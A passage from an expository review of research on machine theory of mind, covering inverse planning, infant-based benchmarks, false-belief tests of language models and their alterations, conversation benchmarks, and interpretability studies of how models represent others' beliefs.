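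*U*(*a*) = *R*(*a*) − *C*(*a*).

The observer also assumes that people usually choose the action with the highest utility, but not always. A common way to write this is

*P*(*a*) = exp(*βU*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*βU*(*a*′)),

where the sum covers every available action *a*′. The number *β* sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At *β* = 0 the choice is random, and at a very high *β* the person almost never makes a mistake.

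Suppose that someone walks past a nearby apple, which would cost 1 to fetch, and picks up an orange farther away, which costs 3. Let *β* be 1. If the two fruits are worth the same to this person, the orange's utility is 2 lower than the apple's, and the probability of choosing it is 1/(1 + *e*²) = 0.12. If the orange is worth 4 more, its utility is 2 higher, and the probability is 0.88. An observer who at first thought these two cases equally likely can apply Bayes' rule:

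*P*(prefers the orange | chose the orange) = 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88.

The same choice is weaker evidence when it takes less effort, as the table shows for three arrangements of the fruit.

| Costs of the orange and the apple | Chance of choosing the orange if both are worth the same | Chance if the orange is worth 4 more | Observer's probability, after the choice, that the orange is worth more |
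|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.88 | 0.998 | 0.53 |

Choosing the orange when it is the nearer fruit is little evidence of a preference, since almost anyone would do the same. The guest's walk around the table is informative because few people would make it without a preference. The result also depends on *β*. If the observer thinks the person chooses almost at random, with *β* = 0.1, even the long walk raises the probability only from 0.50 to 0.55.

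Inverse planning infers people's goals by reversing a model of how they plan. Its accuracy depends on which explanations the observer considers. Suppose the observer adds a third possibility, that the fruits are worth the same to this person, who doesn't mind walking at all. Under that explanation, the person would choose the orange with probability 0.50. If all three explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person prefers oranges falls from 0.88 to 0.59, and the new explanation gets 0.33. Seeing the person walk past an apple again would not distinguish well between these two explanations, but seeing them walk somewhere with no fruit at the end might.

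The person may also not have noticed the apple. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) handles this by inferring goals and beliefs together, with a choice rule of the same form. Another possibility is that the orange is for somebody else. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) found that when two people act together, a model has to represent their relationship explicitly to explain the goals and costs that observers infer. Any alignment method that learns people's values from their behaviour faces the same ambiguities.

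### Networks on the infant tests

Gandhi and colleagues turned the infant experiments into the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB), whose animations Stojnić and colleagues later used with infants. Each test gives a model eight videos of an agent's usual behaviour, followed by an expected and an unexpected ending. The model gets the pair right if its largest prediction error is higher for the unexpected ending. The benchmark also includes 28,000 background episodes for training, which contain agents, objects, walls and keys, but never in the combinations that the test uses.

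The table gives scores for three networks. Two predict the agent's next movement, and the third predicts the next video frame.

| What the model should expect | Movement predictor, simple | Movement predictor, recurrent | Video predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes to the same object, not the same place | 26.3% | 48.3% | 47.6% |
| A preference belongs to one agent | 48.7% | 48.2% | 50.3% |
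| An efficient agent takes an efficient path (time matched) | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| An agent that wasted effort before may do so again | 73.8% | 56.5% | 50.1% |
| The agent fetches a key when a barrier blocks its goal | 47.1% | 56.8% | 62.9% |

The simple network scored well below chance on the first task because it had learned to predict that the agent would be in the same place. The other two usually predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, regardless of which object it had preferred before. All three were excellent at finding short paths, but the recurrent networks predicted efficient movement even for agents that had never moved efficiently. They also tended to predict a direct route to the goal, even when a barrier blocked it. The networks had learned how agents typically move, but very little about individual agents' goals.

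It is fairer to compare the networks with infants than with the answers BIB counts as correct. The infants also expected agents to take efficient paths, but they did not reliably attach preferences to particular agents, so the networks' low scores on the preference task do not clearly show that they do worse than infants. The clearest difference is in recognizing whether an agent's goal is an object or a place, where the infants succeeded and all three networks failed.

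Later systems have done better on BIB. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) describes a model designed for this test, with goals and preferences built in. Hein and Diepold, in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions*, report that a video transformer, a newer type of network, came closer to the infants' expectations than the recurrent networks did but still made qualitative errors. No one appears to have published a retest on a current vision-language model, so BIB's low scores are for small networks from 2021, not the systems people now use.

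*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021), a similar benchmark, includes the trade-off between effort and value that Liu and colleagues studied. Its 8,400 three-dimensional animations show agents jumping over walls, climbing ramps and crossing gaps. Shu and colleagues estimate that a single adult would rate the surprising ending as more surprising than the expected one in 91% of pairs. They compared two systems. ToMnet-G, a neural network, learns to predict an agent's path from examples. BIPaCK uses inverse planning. It rebuilds the scene in a physics engine, infers the agent's rewards and costs from the earlier videos, and plans the path that gives the most reward for the least cost.

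When the training covered every type of scene in the test, ToMnet-G scored 90% and BIPaCK 96%. When Shu and colleagues left one type of scene out of the training and tested on it, ToMnet-G averaged 65% and BIPaCK 94%. ToMnet-G scored only 48% on scenes about the trade-off between effort and value. When the surprising ending showed an agent passing through a wall, ToMnet-G, which had not trained on such scenes, picked it as the surprising one only 5% of the time. It had apparently learned that agents take short paths but not that walls stop them, and predicting where an agent will walk takes both intuitive psychology and intuitive physics.

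BIPaCK had advantages that a household robot would lack. Its main results used the exact position of every object, and Shu and colleagues had built in the assumption that agents pursue objects. The comparison shows how useful a model of planning is, but leaves open whether a network could learn one from much broader data.

### Predicting actions and explaining them

Language models learn from data that includes many descriptions of people wanting things and going to get them. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o had learned a theory from such data, meaning a single causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. Such a model could differ from the human one, but it should be coherent (combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically), abstract (working the same way in different settings) and consistent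 (giving explanations that match its predictions).

In the test for coherence, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside but has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. Muchovej and colleagues gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and desires and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "box" and "basket". They compared its answers with a rule-based model of human reasoning that uses beliefs, desires and costs, and with simpler versions that leave some of these out.

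GPT-4o agreed best with the full model, matching it in 87% of cases according to a 2025 draft of the paper by Muchovej and colleagues. Always answering "box" would do almost as well, because that is the full model's answer in 85% of cases. But GPT-4o agreed with the always-box rule in only 74% of cases. Together these figures imply that it answered "basket" in 63 cases, including 34 of the 36 in which the full model does. It could tell when the walk was worth it, and most of its errors were answering "basket" when Jason had no reason to take the walk.

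To test for abstraction, Muchovej and colleagues moved the problem to a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is action, romance or both. Each case matches one from the fruit version, with waiting in place of walking. GPT-4o's agreement with the full model fell to 60%. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o chose the later film in all 36 cases where the full model does, and in 97 of the 207 where the full model does not. Muchovej and colleagues suggest that the change from effort to time caused the drop. The direction of the errors fits this explanation, since GPT-4o seems to have given little weight to an 85-minute delay.

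The two settings are not perfectly equivalent, however. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, but someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action in an action romance. That person could reasonably wait for a pure action film, and someone who likes both genres could reasonably wait for a film that combines them. This could justify at most 36 of the 97 answers.

Muchovej and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to infer Jason's beliefs, his desires or both from his action. The first column of figures below shows how well its answers about the fruit predicted its answers about the films. The last two columns, from the draft, show how often GPT-4o, given the state it had inferred, would predict the action it had just explained.

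| GPT-4o's task | Correlation between fruit and films | Explanation fits its own prediction, fruit | Explanation fits its own prediction, films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the action | 0.48 | – | – |
| Infer beliefs | 0.78 | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Infer desires | 0.18 | 57.6% | 83.5% |
| Infer both | 0.39 | 55.6% | 88.9% |

If a model applied one general theory in both settings, the correlations between its inferences should be close to 1. A model that infers that Jason likes apples from seeing him cross a room should also infer that he likes action films when he waits for one. Only the inferences about beliefs came near that level of correlation, and the inferences about desires were almost unrelated across the two settings.

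GPT-4o might still have had a separate theory for each setting, which the last two columns test. A consistent theory would score close to 100% even if its predictions were wrong. GPT-4o fell short of that in both settings, and it also failed a stricter test that compares its inferences with those that Bayes' rule derives from its predictions. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions and explanations are unrelated. That is nearly right for the fruit. When GPT-4o inferred both beliefs and desires, its explanation fitted in 10 of 18 cases, and a randomly chosen explanation would fit in about 9. For the films it fitted in 16 of 18, which is too many for the two to be unrelated. The evidence against a general theory is therefore stronger than the evidence that GPT-4o has no usable model in any setting.

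Muchovej and colleagues tested GPT-4o in November 2024. They expected other language models to do similarly, but no one appears to have published a rerun on a newer one. Results for GPT-4o may be a poor guide to its successors. On a false-belief task in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 assigned almost 100% probability to the answer that fitted the character's belief in every condition, while GPT-4o assigned it between 43% and about 77%. But GPT-4o also succeeded on one kind of task in Muchovej and colleagues' tests before they changed the setting.

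Developers can also supply the missing consistency from outside the language model. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes preferences an agent might have and judges how likely each action would be under each proposal. Inverse planning then infers the agent's preferences from the observed actions. When this inference uses Bayes' rule, the explanations have to match the predictions, so any mistakes in the predictions carry over to the explanations. If the language model assumes that people hardly mind waiting, as GPT-4o seems to have done, the system will underestimate how much someone who waited 90 minutes for a film wanted to see it.

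## Beliefs that differ from the facts

An observer who overlooks a person's mistaken belief can also misread the person's goals. For example, a guest may walk round the house to a locked back door because they think it is unlocked. An observer who assumes the guest knows the door is locked could wrongly conclude that the guest wants to find it locked.

### When children pass

In the original false-belief task, Wimmer and Perner (1983) told children about Maxi, a boy who leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. His mother then moves it to a green cupboard, and the children had to say where Maxi would look when he came home. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds.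 Guessing between two cupboards would be right half the time, so the youngest children were not guessing. They seem to have pointed to where the chocolate really was.

Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) reported signs that children understand false beliefs at a much younger age. Infants of 15 months watched an actor put a toy in one of two boxes, and the toy then moved to the other box while the actor could not see. The infants looked longer when the actor reached into the box that now held the toy, as if they had expected the actor to reach into the first box.

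The usual doubts about looking time apply here. An infant may also predict the reach without any idea of belief, having noticed that people reach for things where they last put them. Several laboratories have since failed to reproduce findings of this kind, particularly in tests that record where a child looks in anticipation of an action. ManyBabies, the consortium that repeated the helper experiment, designed its second project, ManyBabies 2, to test a simpler ability: whether toddlers aged 18 to 27 months look ahead differently when a character knows where something is and when the character does not. Even a clear success would show only that toddlers distinguish knowledge from ignorance, which is less than understanding a false belief.

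Children begin to answer the spoken question correctly at about age four, and most can do so a few years later. That result is well established, but the claim about infants is still disputed. Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe two positions: one side argues that children under two can pass if the test requires little language, and the other that only a test in language can show an understanding of false beliefs.

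Language may also help children acquire the ability. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite studies that link success on the task to mastery of verbs such as "think" and the clauses that follow them, as in "Maxi thinks that the chocolate is in the cupboard". If children learn part of the ability from language, a network trained on text might learn that part too.

### Kosinski's passes and Ullman's alterations

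In 2023 Kosinski argued that theory of mind might have emerged in language models without anyone intending it. The evidence came from 40 new false-belief tasks, written by a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do. In some controls the character had seen the truth or found the container open, and in others the two objects were swapped, so a model could not pass by always naming what the label said.

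Ullman replied within weeks with small changes to such stories, in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). Suppose a host keeps coffee beans in an old tin labelled "tea". Mara, who is staying there for the first time, finds the closed tin and reads the label, so she believes it contains tea. If the beans are instead in a clear glass jar with the same label, Mara can see them, so she believes the jar contains coffee. The second story has almost the same wording but a different answer, so it tests whether a model works out Mara's belief from what she can see or recognizes a mislabelled container and gives the answer that usually follows.

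*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 gave the label a probability of 95% on a story of this type. It also reports that when Shapira and colleagues made the same change throughout a set of Kosinski's stories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time. Guessing between the two contents would have been right 50% of the time, so the models favored the wrong answer.

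*Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) offers the possible explanation that developers may have trained newer models on false-belief tasks, directly or through human feedback, which would teach a model to attribute false beliefs to characters whenever a story resembles those tasks. A story with a transparent container would then be a good way to detect this error. The paper concludes that passing a few separate tasks is too little evidence that language models have a theory of mind, but it does not conclude that they lack one.

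### Where the transparent container goes wrong

Pi and colleagues looked for which step in the reasoning fails. They took 14 stories with a transparent container and added a few words at a time. Each addition stated one inference that a human reader makes without noticing. They ran each version 20 times.

| What the story says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
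| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| After reading the label, she looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognizes what the label says | – | 27% |
| She looks and visualizes what is inside | – | 56% |
| She looks and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |

Explaining transparency made no difference, so misunderstanding the word probably did not cause the models' errors. GPT-4 did well only when the story stated that the character recognized the contents. The fourth row shows that the extra sentence did not help merely by pushing the label further back in the text.

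Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns, because it could reason from what the character knew once it had that information. A sceptic could answer that the last version solves most of the problem for the model. Inferring that someone who looks at a glass jar of coffee knows it holds coffee is already part of understanding minds, and GPT-4 did not do it. On both readings, GPT-4 failed to get from what a person can see to what the person knows.

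### People fail some alterations too

These arguments assume that the alterations make no difference to people. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. People, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B all scored close to the maximum on the standard false-belief test, on both published and newly written items. The GPT models did badly on the altered versions, as Ullman had found, but the 757 people who took those versions also failed half of them.

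A failure on an altered story is therefore weak evidence that a system has no theory of mind, because many people fail too. Strachan and colleagues point out that the alterations also change the physical scene. A person or model that fails may have kept to the familiar script, or may not have considered what can be seen through transparent objects. The models may still lack a theory of mind, however. People who read a short story carelessly in an experiment may still behave sensibly in front of a real glass jar, but nobody has shown that the same is true of models.

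Another of their tests shows how easily the wording of a question can hide an ability. In stories about a faux pas, a character unknowingly says something hurtful, for example by calling a friend's curtains ugly without knowing that they are brand new. GPT-4 scored well below people when asked whether the speaker knew. It almost never said yes, but answered that the story did not give enough information. When the researchers asked instead whether the speaker more likely knew or did not know, GPT-4 answered every item correctly, so it had been able to infer the speaker's ignorance even though it had not given that answer to the first question.

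Alterations written by hand cover only the changes that a researcher thinks of. Sclar and colleagues automated the process with ExploreToM, which *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) lists as using A*, a search algorithm, to generate stories adversarially. The search looks for plots that models get wrong, and GPT-4o's accuracy on the resulting stories fell to as low as 9%. That figure can't be compared with the others here because the stories were selected for being hard for models. It shows, however, that a model with near-perfect scores on the classic stories still failed on many others.

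### Reasoning models on altered stories

Later studies have tried altered tasks on newer models. Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) wrote seven stories for *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind* and changed each in up to ten ways. This gave 1,088 questions, including controls. They tested six open models, from Llama 2 to DBRX, first asking only for an answer and then asking for the character's belief after every sentence. The table gives average accuracy on the false-belief questions for the original stories and six of the changes.

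| Version of the story | Answer alone | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.2% | 89.6% |
| Irrelevant details added | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| A known trickster gives the information | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| The container is transparent | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| The character cannot make sense of the label | 35.4% | 27.1% |
| The character infers the contents from someone's feelings | 37.6% | 25.5% |
| The object is on something instead of in it | 32.9% | 24.2% |

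Writing out the steps made the models much more accurate on the original stories and the trickster, but less accurate on three of the other changes. Nickel and colleagues suggest that as the steps accumulate, the models lose track of details given early on, such as that the character can't read. The scores for single models are rough because they appear to be percentages of 14 answers or fewer, so one answer can change a score by seven points or more. The study also had no human comparison group, which matters given what Strachan and colleagues found.

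Models trained to reason at length before answering do much better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini on new stories that followed Ullman's principles and that the models could not have seen. The models got most of them right. Claude did worse with its reasoning switched off. In one story, Jake fills a shoe box with toys, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, but it changed its answer when asked why. De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning training makes a model better at finding an answer it could already reach, rather than giving it a new kind of social understanding.

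Almost every model failed on two of the new stories. One again has a transparent container, and only GPT-5 got partial credit for it. In the other, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and while he is out Lin moves it onto a suitcase in the same room. Adu will see the flower as soon as he walks in. Every model scored zero on this story. In its reasoning, Claude classified the story as a classic false-belief task and predicted that Adu would go to the chest.

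De Haan and colleagues think that a reader has to picture the room to notice the difference. The evidence is a couple of questions per story with no human comparison, and "where will he look?" could mean the first glance through the door. Still, the failures resemble those that Pi and colleagues and Nickel and colleagues found. The models often answer correctly that an absent person misses a change, but they are less reliable about which changes remain in plain view afterwards. Judging that takes some everyday physics of surfaces and containers. The robot that clears the table needs the same knowledge to judge whether a returning guest will notice that the letter has moved.

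### What language statistics teach

Researchers can't inspect the training data of commercial models, so a model may score well because it saw the test in training. Two 2026 studies avoided this problem by using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with stories that Trott and colleagues had written in 2023. There are 12 stories about a moved object, each in 16 versions, for a total of 192. The character is away when the object moves in half of the versions, and so has a false belief, but watches it move in the rest. The versions also vary which location the text mentions first and last, and whether it ends with what the character thinks ("John thinks the book is in the ...") or does ("John looks for the book in the ...").

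The model does not have to answer a question. The researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the two possible endings:

log odds = ln *P*(original location) − ln *P*(new location).

If the book started in the box, and a model gives "box" a probability of 0.30 and "basket" 0.10, the log odds of "box" over "basket" are ln 3, or about 1.1. The log odds should be positive when the character did not see the move and negative when the character saw it.

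*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models. In 14 of them (34%), the log odds depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move, always in the right direction. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%, while 613 people who each completed one story were right 82.7% of the time. Larger models did better, by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. No model's probabilities fully accounted for the effect of the character's knowledge on people's answers. So the statistics of language, at least as models of this size learn them, explain only part of people's sensitivity to what a character knows, and the rest may come from other sources. Current commercial models are far larger and have had much more post-training, so 74.5% is a poor guide to how well they would do.

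Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open models on the same 192 versions. Larger models did better when the character's belief was false but worse when it was true, a flaw that most false-belief tests would miss. The difference was largely due to the word "thinks", which made the models more accurate on false beliefs and less accurate on true ones.

Ordinary speech offers a plausible reason for this. Someone who is sure that Bo went to the shop would say "Alex knows that Bo went to the shop", so "Alex thinks that Bo went to the shop" suggests that Bo may not have gone. From many such sentences, a model can learn to treat "thinks" as a sign that the belief may be false. Trott and colleagues found that people show the same tendency, and that its size in people falls within the range found across models. Fine-tuning on instructions reduced the effect in models, and further training for reasoning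 increased it.

A test that contained only false-belief stories would not reveal this bias, because a model that always chose the original location would score 100% on it, compared with 50% on the balanced set. The bias is also consistent with the glass jar and flower results, where models attribute a false belief to someone who can see the truth. Success on the stories does not require mechanisms specific to reasoning about minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) found that parts of a model that register an outdated belief respond similarly to an outdated photograph.

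### Everything that everyone believes

Classic stories no longer separate good models from better ones. According to *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), models score almost perfectly on several older tests with only step-by-step reasoning. One response is to test more broadly. For *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) assembled over 8,000 items in two languages from 46 kinds of psychological test, had 49 people validate them, and ran 22 models, including GPT-5.1. Six of the tests deal only with beliefs, including beliefs about other people's beliefs and misunderstandings caused by someone's false belief. Performance varied widely between kinds of test, so a high score on the Maxi story does not reliably predict scores on the others.

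Another response is to ask for more than the final answer. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly predict that Bob will look in the box but wrongly infer that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob didn't see the move, so he has no reason to think this. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) checks for such errors by having models list what every character in a story believes. It uses 895 short stories with 22,343 reference statements.

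The score, *F*₁, combines precision *P*, the share of the model's statements that match the reference list, with recall *R*, the share of the reference list that the model found:

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If a model listed 20 beliefs and 15 of them matched the 30 in the reference, its precision *P* would be 0.75, its recall *R* 0.50 and its *F*₁ 0.60. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 61.6 out of 100. Models were better at listing the facts of a story than at assigning beliefs to particular characters. Some answered every ordinary question about a story correctly but credited a character with knowledge of an event the character had missed. Gemma 3 27B came second at listing beliefs and ninth at answering questions.

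The figure of 61.6 is uncertain, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference statements, and it scored only 72.9 when tested against human-written statements. GPT-5 judged which statements matched, and when Bawatneh and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B instead, scores rose by 14 to 19 points.

In a second test, models received the reference beliefs and labelled each in seven ways, such as whether it was true and who had access to the information. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 85.95% overall. That average overstates the models' ability, because always giving the most common answer would score 91.5% on one of the seven labels. The ten models scored between 56% and 75% on who had access to the information. This weakness matters most for an assistant that works with several people, because it has to know which of them already have a given piece of information.

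### Conversations

A belief in a story usually changes once or not at all, but people in conversation often correct each other. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, had a language model play both sides of conversations in which somebody changes their mind at a planned point. For example, a customer might assume that a restaurant takes same-day bookings and then learn that it needs 24 hours' notice. The resulting test, DToM-Track, has 5,794 questions with four options each, so random guessing would score about 25%.

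Six models averaged 63.9% on questions about what a person believes after a change and 27.7% on questions about what the person believed before it. They could usually tell when the change happened (67.5%). Llama 3.3 70B scored highest on the earlier belief, at 40.9%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.1%, well below chance, probably because the wrong options can include the person's new belief and the model chose it.

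Earlier beliefs matter because people act on them. If the customer invited friends for that evening before learning about the notice, only the old belief explains the invitation. But the models tested were all older or smaller ones, and language models wrote and checked the conversations. Nguyen and colleagues also did not test people, so some of the questions may confuse humans too.

FANToM, published by Kim and colleagues in 2023, compares models with people. Its conversations involve several people, some of whom arrive late or leave partway through and so miss part of what is said. A model reads the whole conversation and then answers a set of questions about one piece of information: what a given person believes about it, who has access to it, and who could answer a question about it. On the strict measure, a model gets credit only if it answers every question in the set correctly. In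 2023 the best model, GPT-4, scored 12.3 out of 100, and people scored 87.5.

In a 2026 rerun, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. No one appears to have published scores for models released since. The rerun used 174 of the original 870 sets, chosen to keep the same mix of types. With that many sets, chance could move a score of 67.4 by about seven points either way, much less than the 20-point gap between GPT-5.5 and people. The rerun also used a small language model to mark the answers, whereas the original matched text, so some of the rise since 2023 may come from fairer marking.

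The strict measure also makes small error rates look large. A model that got each of five questions right 92% of the time, independently, would get the whole set right only 66% of the time. A person who has followed the conversation tends to get all the questions right or to go wrong in one consistent way. People's scores hardly varied with the type of question, but the models did better at choosing between two stated beliefs than at listing everyone who knew something. This suggests that the models work out each answer separately more than people do.

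Two kinds of mistake stood out. Sometimes a model answered as if a person who joined late knew what the others had said earlier, apparently because the earlier conversation was in the model's input. A household assistant that made this mistake would not tell a late guest that the back door was locked. Other times, a model left people off the list of those who knew something unless they had explicitly shown it, much as GPT-4 had not given a definite answer about the curtains.

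Some of the test items are faulty. In one, a man describes a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina arrives, and the man greets her as Elena. The official answer is that he believes Nina has not heard about the tradition. A model answered that he believes she has heard about it, since he seems to mistake her for Elena, which is at least as good an answer. Errors like this lower the models' scores, though people scored 87.5 on the original set.

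### Playing against someone

In all these tests, the model is an observer with full information. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested models as players in the inspection game. An employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect, and each does better by anticipating the other. Models and 67 people played 150 rounds as the employee against a program that adapted to what they seemed to expect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much less, but all three improved when the prompt told them to predict the employer's move before choosing, and GPT-4.1 then did as well as people.

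Some models played better without predicting their opponent better. With the new prompt, DeepSeek and Gemini both earned more than before, although DeepSeek's predictions were no more accurate than chance and Gemini's were less accurate than chance. Players who changed their choice more often tended to earn more in this game, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models less likely to repeat the same choice.

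In the second game, GPT-5 and 184 people played rock-paper-scissors against three programs of increasing sophistication. GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit each opponent and did better than the people. However, the people had three seconds for each choice (four in the inspection game), while GPT-5 could reason for as long as it needed before every move.

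## How language models work out a false belief

Two models can both answer correctly about Maxi's chocolate, one by combining what happened with what Maxi saw and the other by completing a familiar plot. Test scores often can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have used probes and causal interventions on models whose parameters anyone can download.

### Two points of view in one network

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B, a small language model, stories about people who do or do not notice a change. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or misses it. Each story came with a statement, such as that the pitcher contains almond milk. They trained two probes on every attention head, a component that moves information between words.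 One was trained to predict whether the statement was true, and the other whether Noor would believe it.

Noor's view of a statement depends on both the kind of milk it mentions and whether she saw the swap. She accepts the statement about almond milk and rejects the one about oat milk if she saw the swap, and does the reverse if she did not. A probe that picked up only the kind of milk, or only whether Noor was watching, would be right half the time. The probe for Noor's view did no better than that for most heads, but it was more than 80% accurate for a group in the middle layers. Probes detected the truth of the statement much more easily, in many heads across most of the network.

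Mistral also tended to answer according to the facts rather than the character's belief. It was right about the belief 95% of the time when the belief was true and 33% when it was false. Zhu and colleagues then shifted the model's activations in the direction that marks a statement as true for the character but false in fact. Accuracy on false beliefs rose to 66%, and accuracy on true ones fell to 85%. The share of stories in which Mistral got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right rose from 31% to 58%, while random directions made almost no difference. In DeepSeek-7B, the same kind of edit raised accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%, because the edit mostly made the model more likely to treat a character as mistaken.

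*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and Shi, 2024) found that larger models and fine-tuned models represent other people's beliefs more clearly, although changes to the prompt could disrupt these representations. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) similarly reports that many heads in one model that processes video encode the main character's belief, and *Video-Only ToM* (2026) reports that the relevant heads in such models are mainly in the middle layers.

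Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, place this information in the early layers instead. They gave a model the text of a negotiation, copied its activations into a second copy of the model, and asked the second copy questions about the negotiators. Activations from the first few layers worked best, though accuracy on beliefs was only about 20% to 28%. Early activations are still close to the text, so the second copy may have worked out the beliefs on its own, in which case the result doesn't conflict with the others.

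### Swapping one head between two stories

Sahin and colleagues tested whether the parts of a model that handle beliefs also handle anything else. Their main model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, has 48 layers, each with 40 attention heads. In one of their stories, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue, and its owner then drives it to Juniper Lane. Alice either sees the move or misses it, and the model has to say where she would go to find the truck.

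Each test uses two versions of a story. The researchers run the model on the donor version and save the output of one head at the last token of the prompt. They then run the model on the receiving version, replace that head's output with the saved one, and let the rest of the network run as usual. The table shows the three kinds of story pair.

| What differs | Donor version | Receiving version | Answer the swap should favour |
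|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Alice's belief is outdated | Elm to Juniper, unseen (answer: Elm) | Juniper to Elm, seen (answer: Elm) | Juniper |
| The answer | Elm to Juniper, unseen (answer: Elm) | Juniper to Elm, unseen (answer: Juniper) | Elm |
| Both | Elm to Juniper, unseen (answer: Elm) | Elm to Juniper, seen (answer: Juniper) | Elm |

In the first kind of pair, both versions have the same answer, so a head that carried the answer would push the model toward Elm Avenue, which it already favours. A head that carried only the information that Alice's belief is out of date would instead push the model toward Juniper Lane, where the truck was before it moved.

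The score for a head is the change in the model's preference between the two answers:

*s* = [*f*(favoured) − *f*(correct)] after the swap − [*f*(favoured) − *f*(correct)] before the swap.

Here *f* is the logit, the raw score that the model gives an answer before converting scores to probabilities. "Favoured" is the answer in the last column, and "correct" is the right answer for the receiving version. Suppose Juniper Lane scores 3 logits below Elm Avenue before the swap and 1 below it afterward. Then *s* = −1 − (−3) = 2, and the odds for Elm Avenue over Juniper Lane fall from about 20 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1. The model still answers Elm Avenue, but *s* measures the head's contribution even though the answer hasn't changed.

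Sahin and colleagues did this for all 1,920 heads. The heads that register an outdated belief were mainly in layers 29 to 35, a little past the middle of the network. Those that fetch the answer were mainly in layers 36 to 46. Few heads did both, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.21.

For pairs that differ in both respects, a head's score was also close to the sum of its scores from the other two tests. The correlation with that sum was 0.98, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for the two parts separately. A head's layer alone does not explain the match, because shuffling the heads within each layer never brought the correlation above about 0.45. Google's Gemma-2-27B gave almost the same result.

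### Beliefs, photographs and Python

In a second set of stories, a photographer takes a picture of the truck on Elm Avenue before the owner drives it away, and the question is where the photograph shows the truck. The answer is again an outdated location, but no one has a false belief. A third set uses Python, a programming language. After `b = a.copy()`, *b* is a separate list that keeps its old values when *a* changes. After `b = a`, *b* is only another name for the same list, so it changes too. The model has to give a value from *b* after *a* changes.

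Mostly the same heads registered the outdated belief, the outdated photograph and the outdated copy. The heads' scores for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and 0.87 with those for code. A head could matter in two tasks but carry a different signal in each, so Sahin and colleagues also moved the signal between tasks. For 22 of the heads, they calculated the average difference in output between outdated and up-to-date prompts and added it to the heads' output on other prompts. They matched the size of the change to that for the belief prompts, so only its direction came from the other task.

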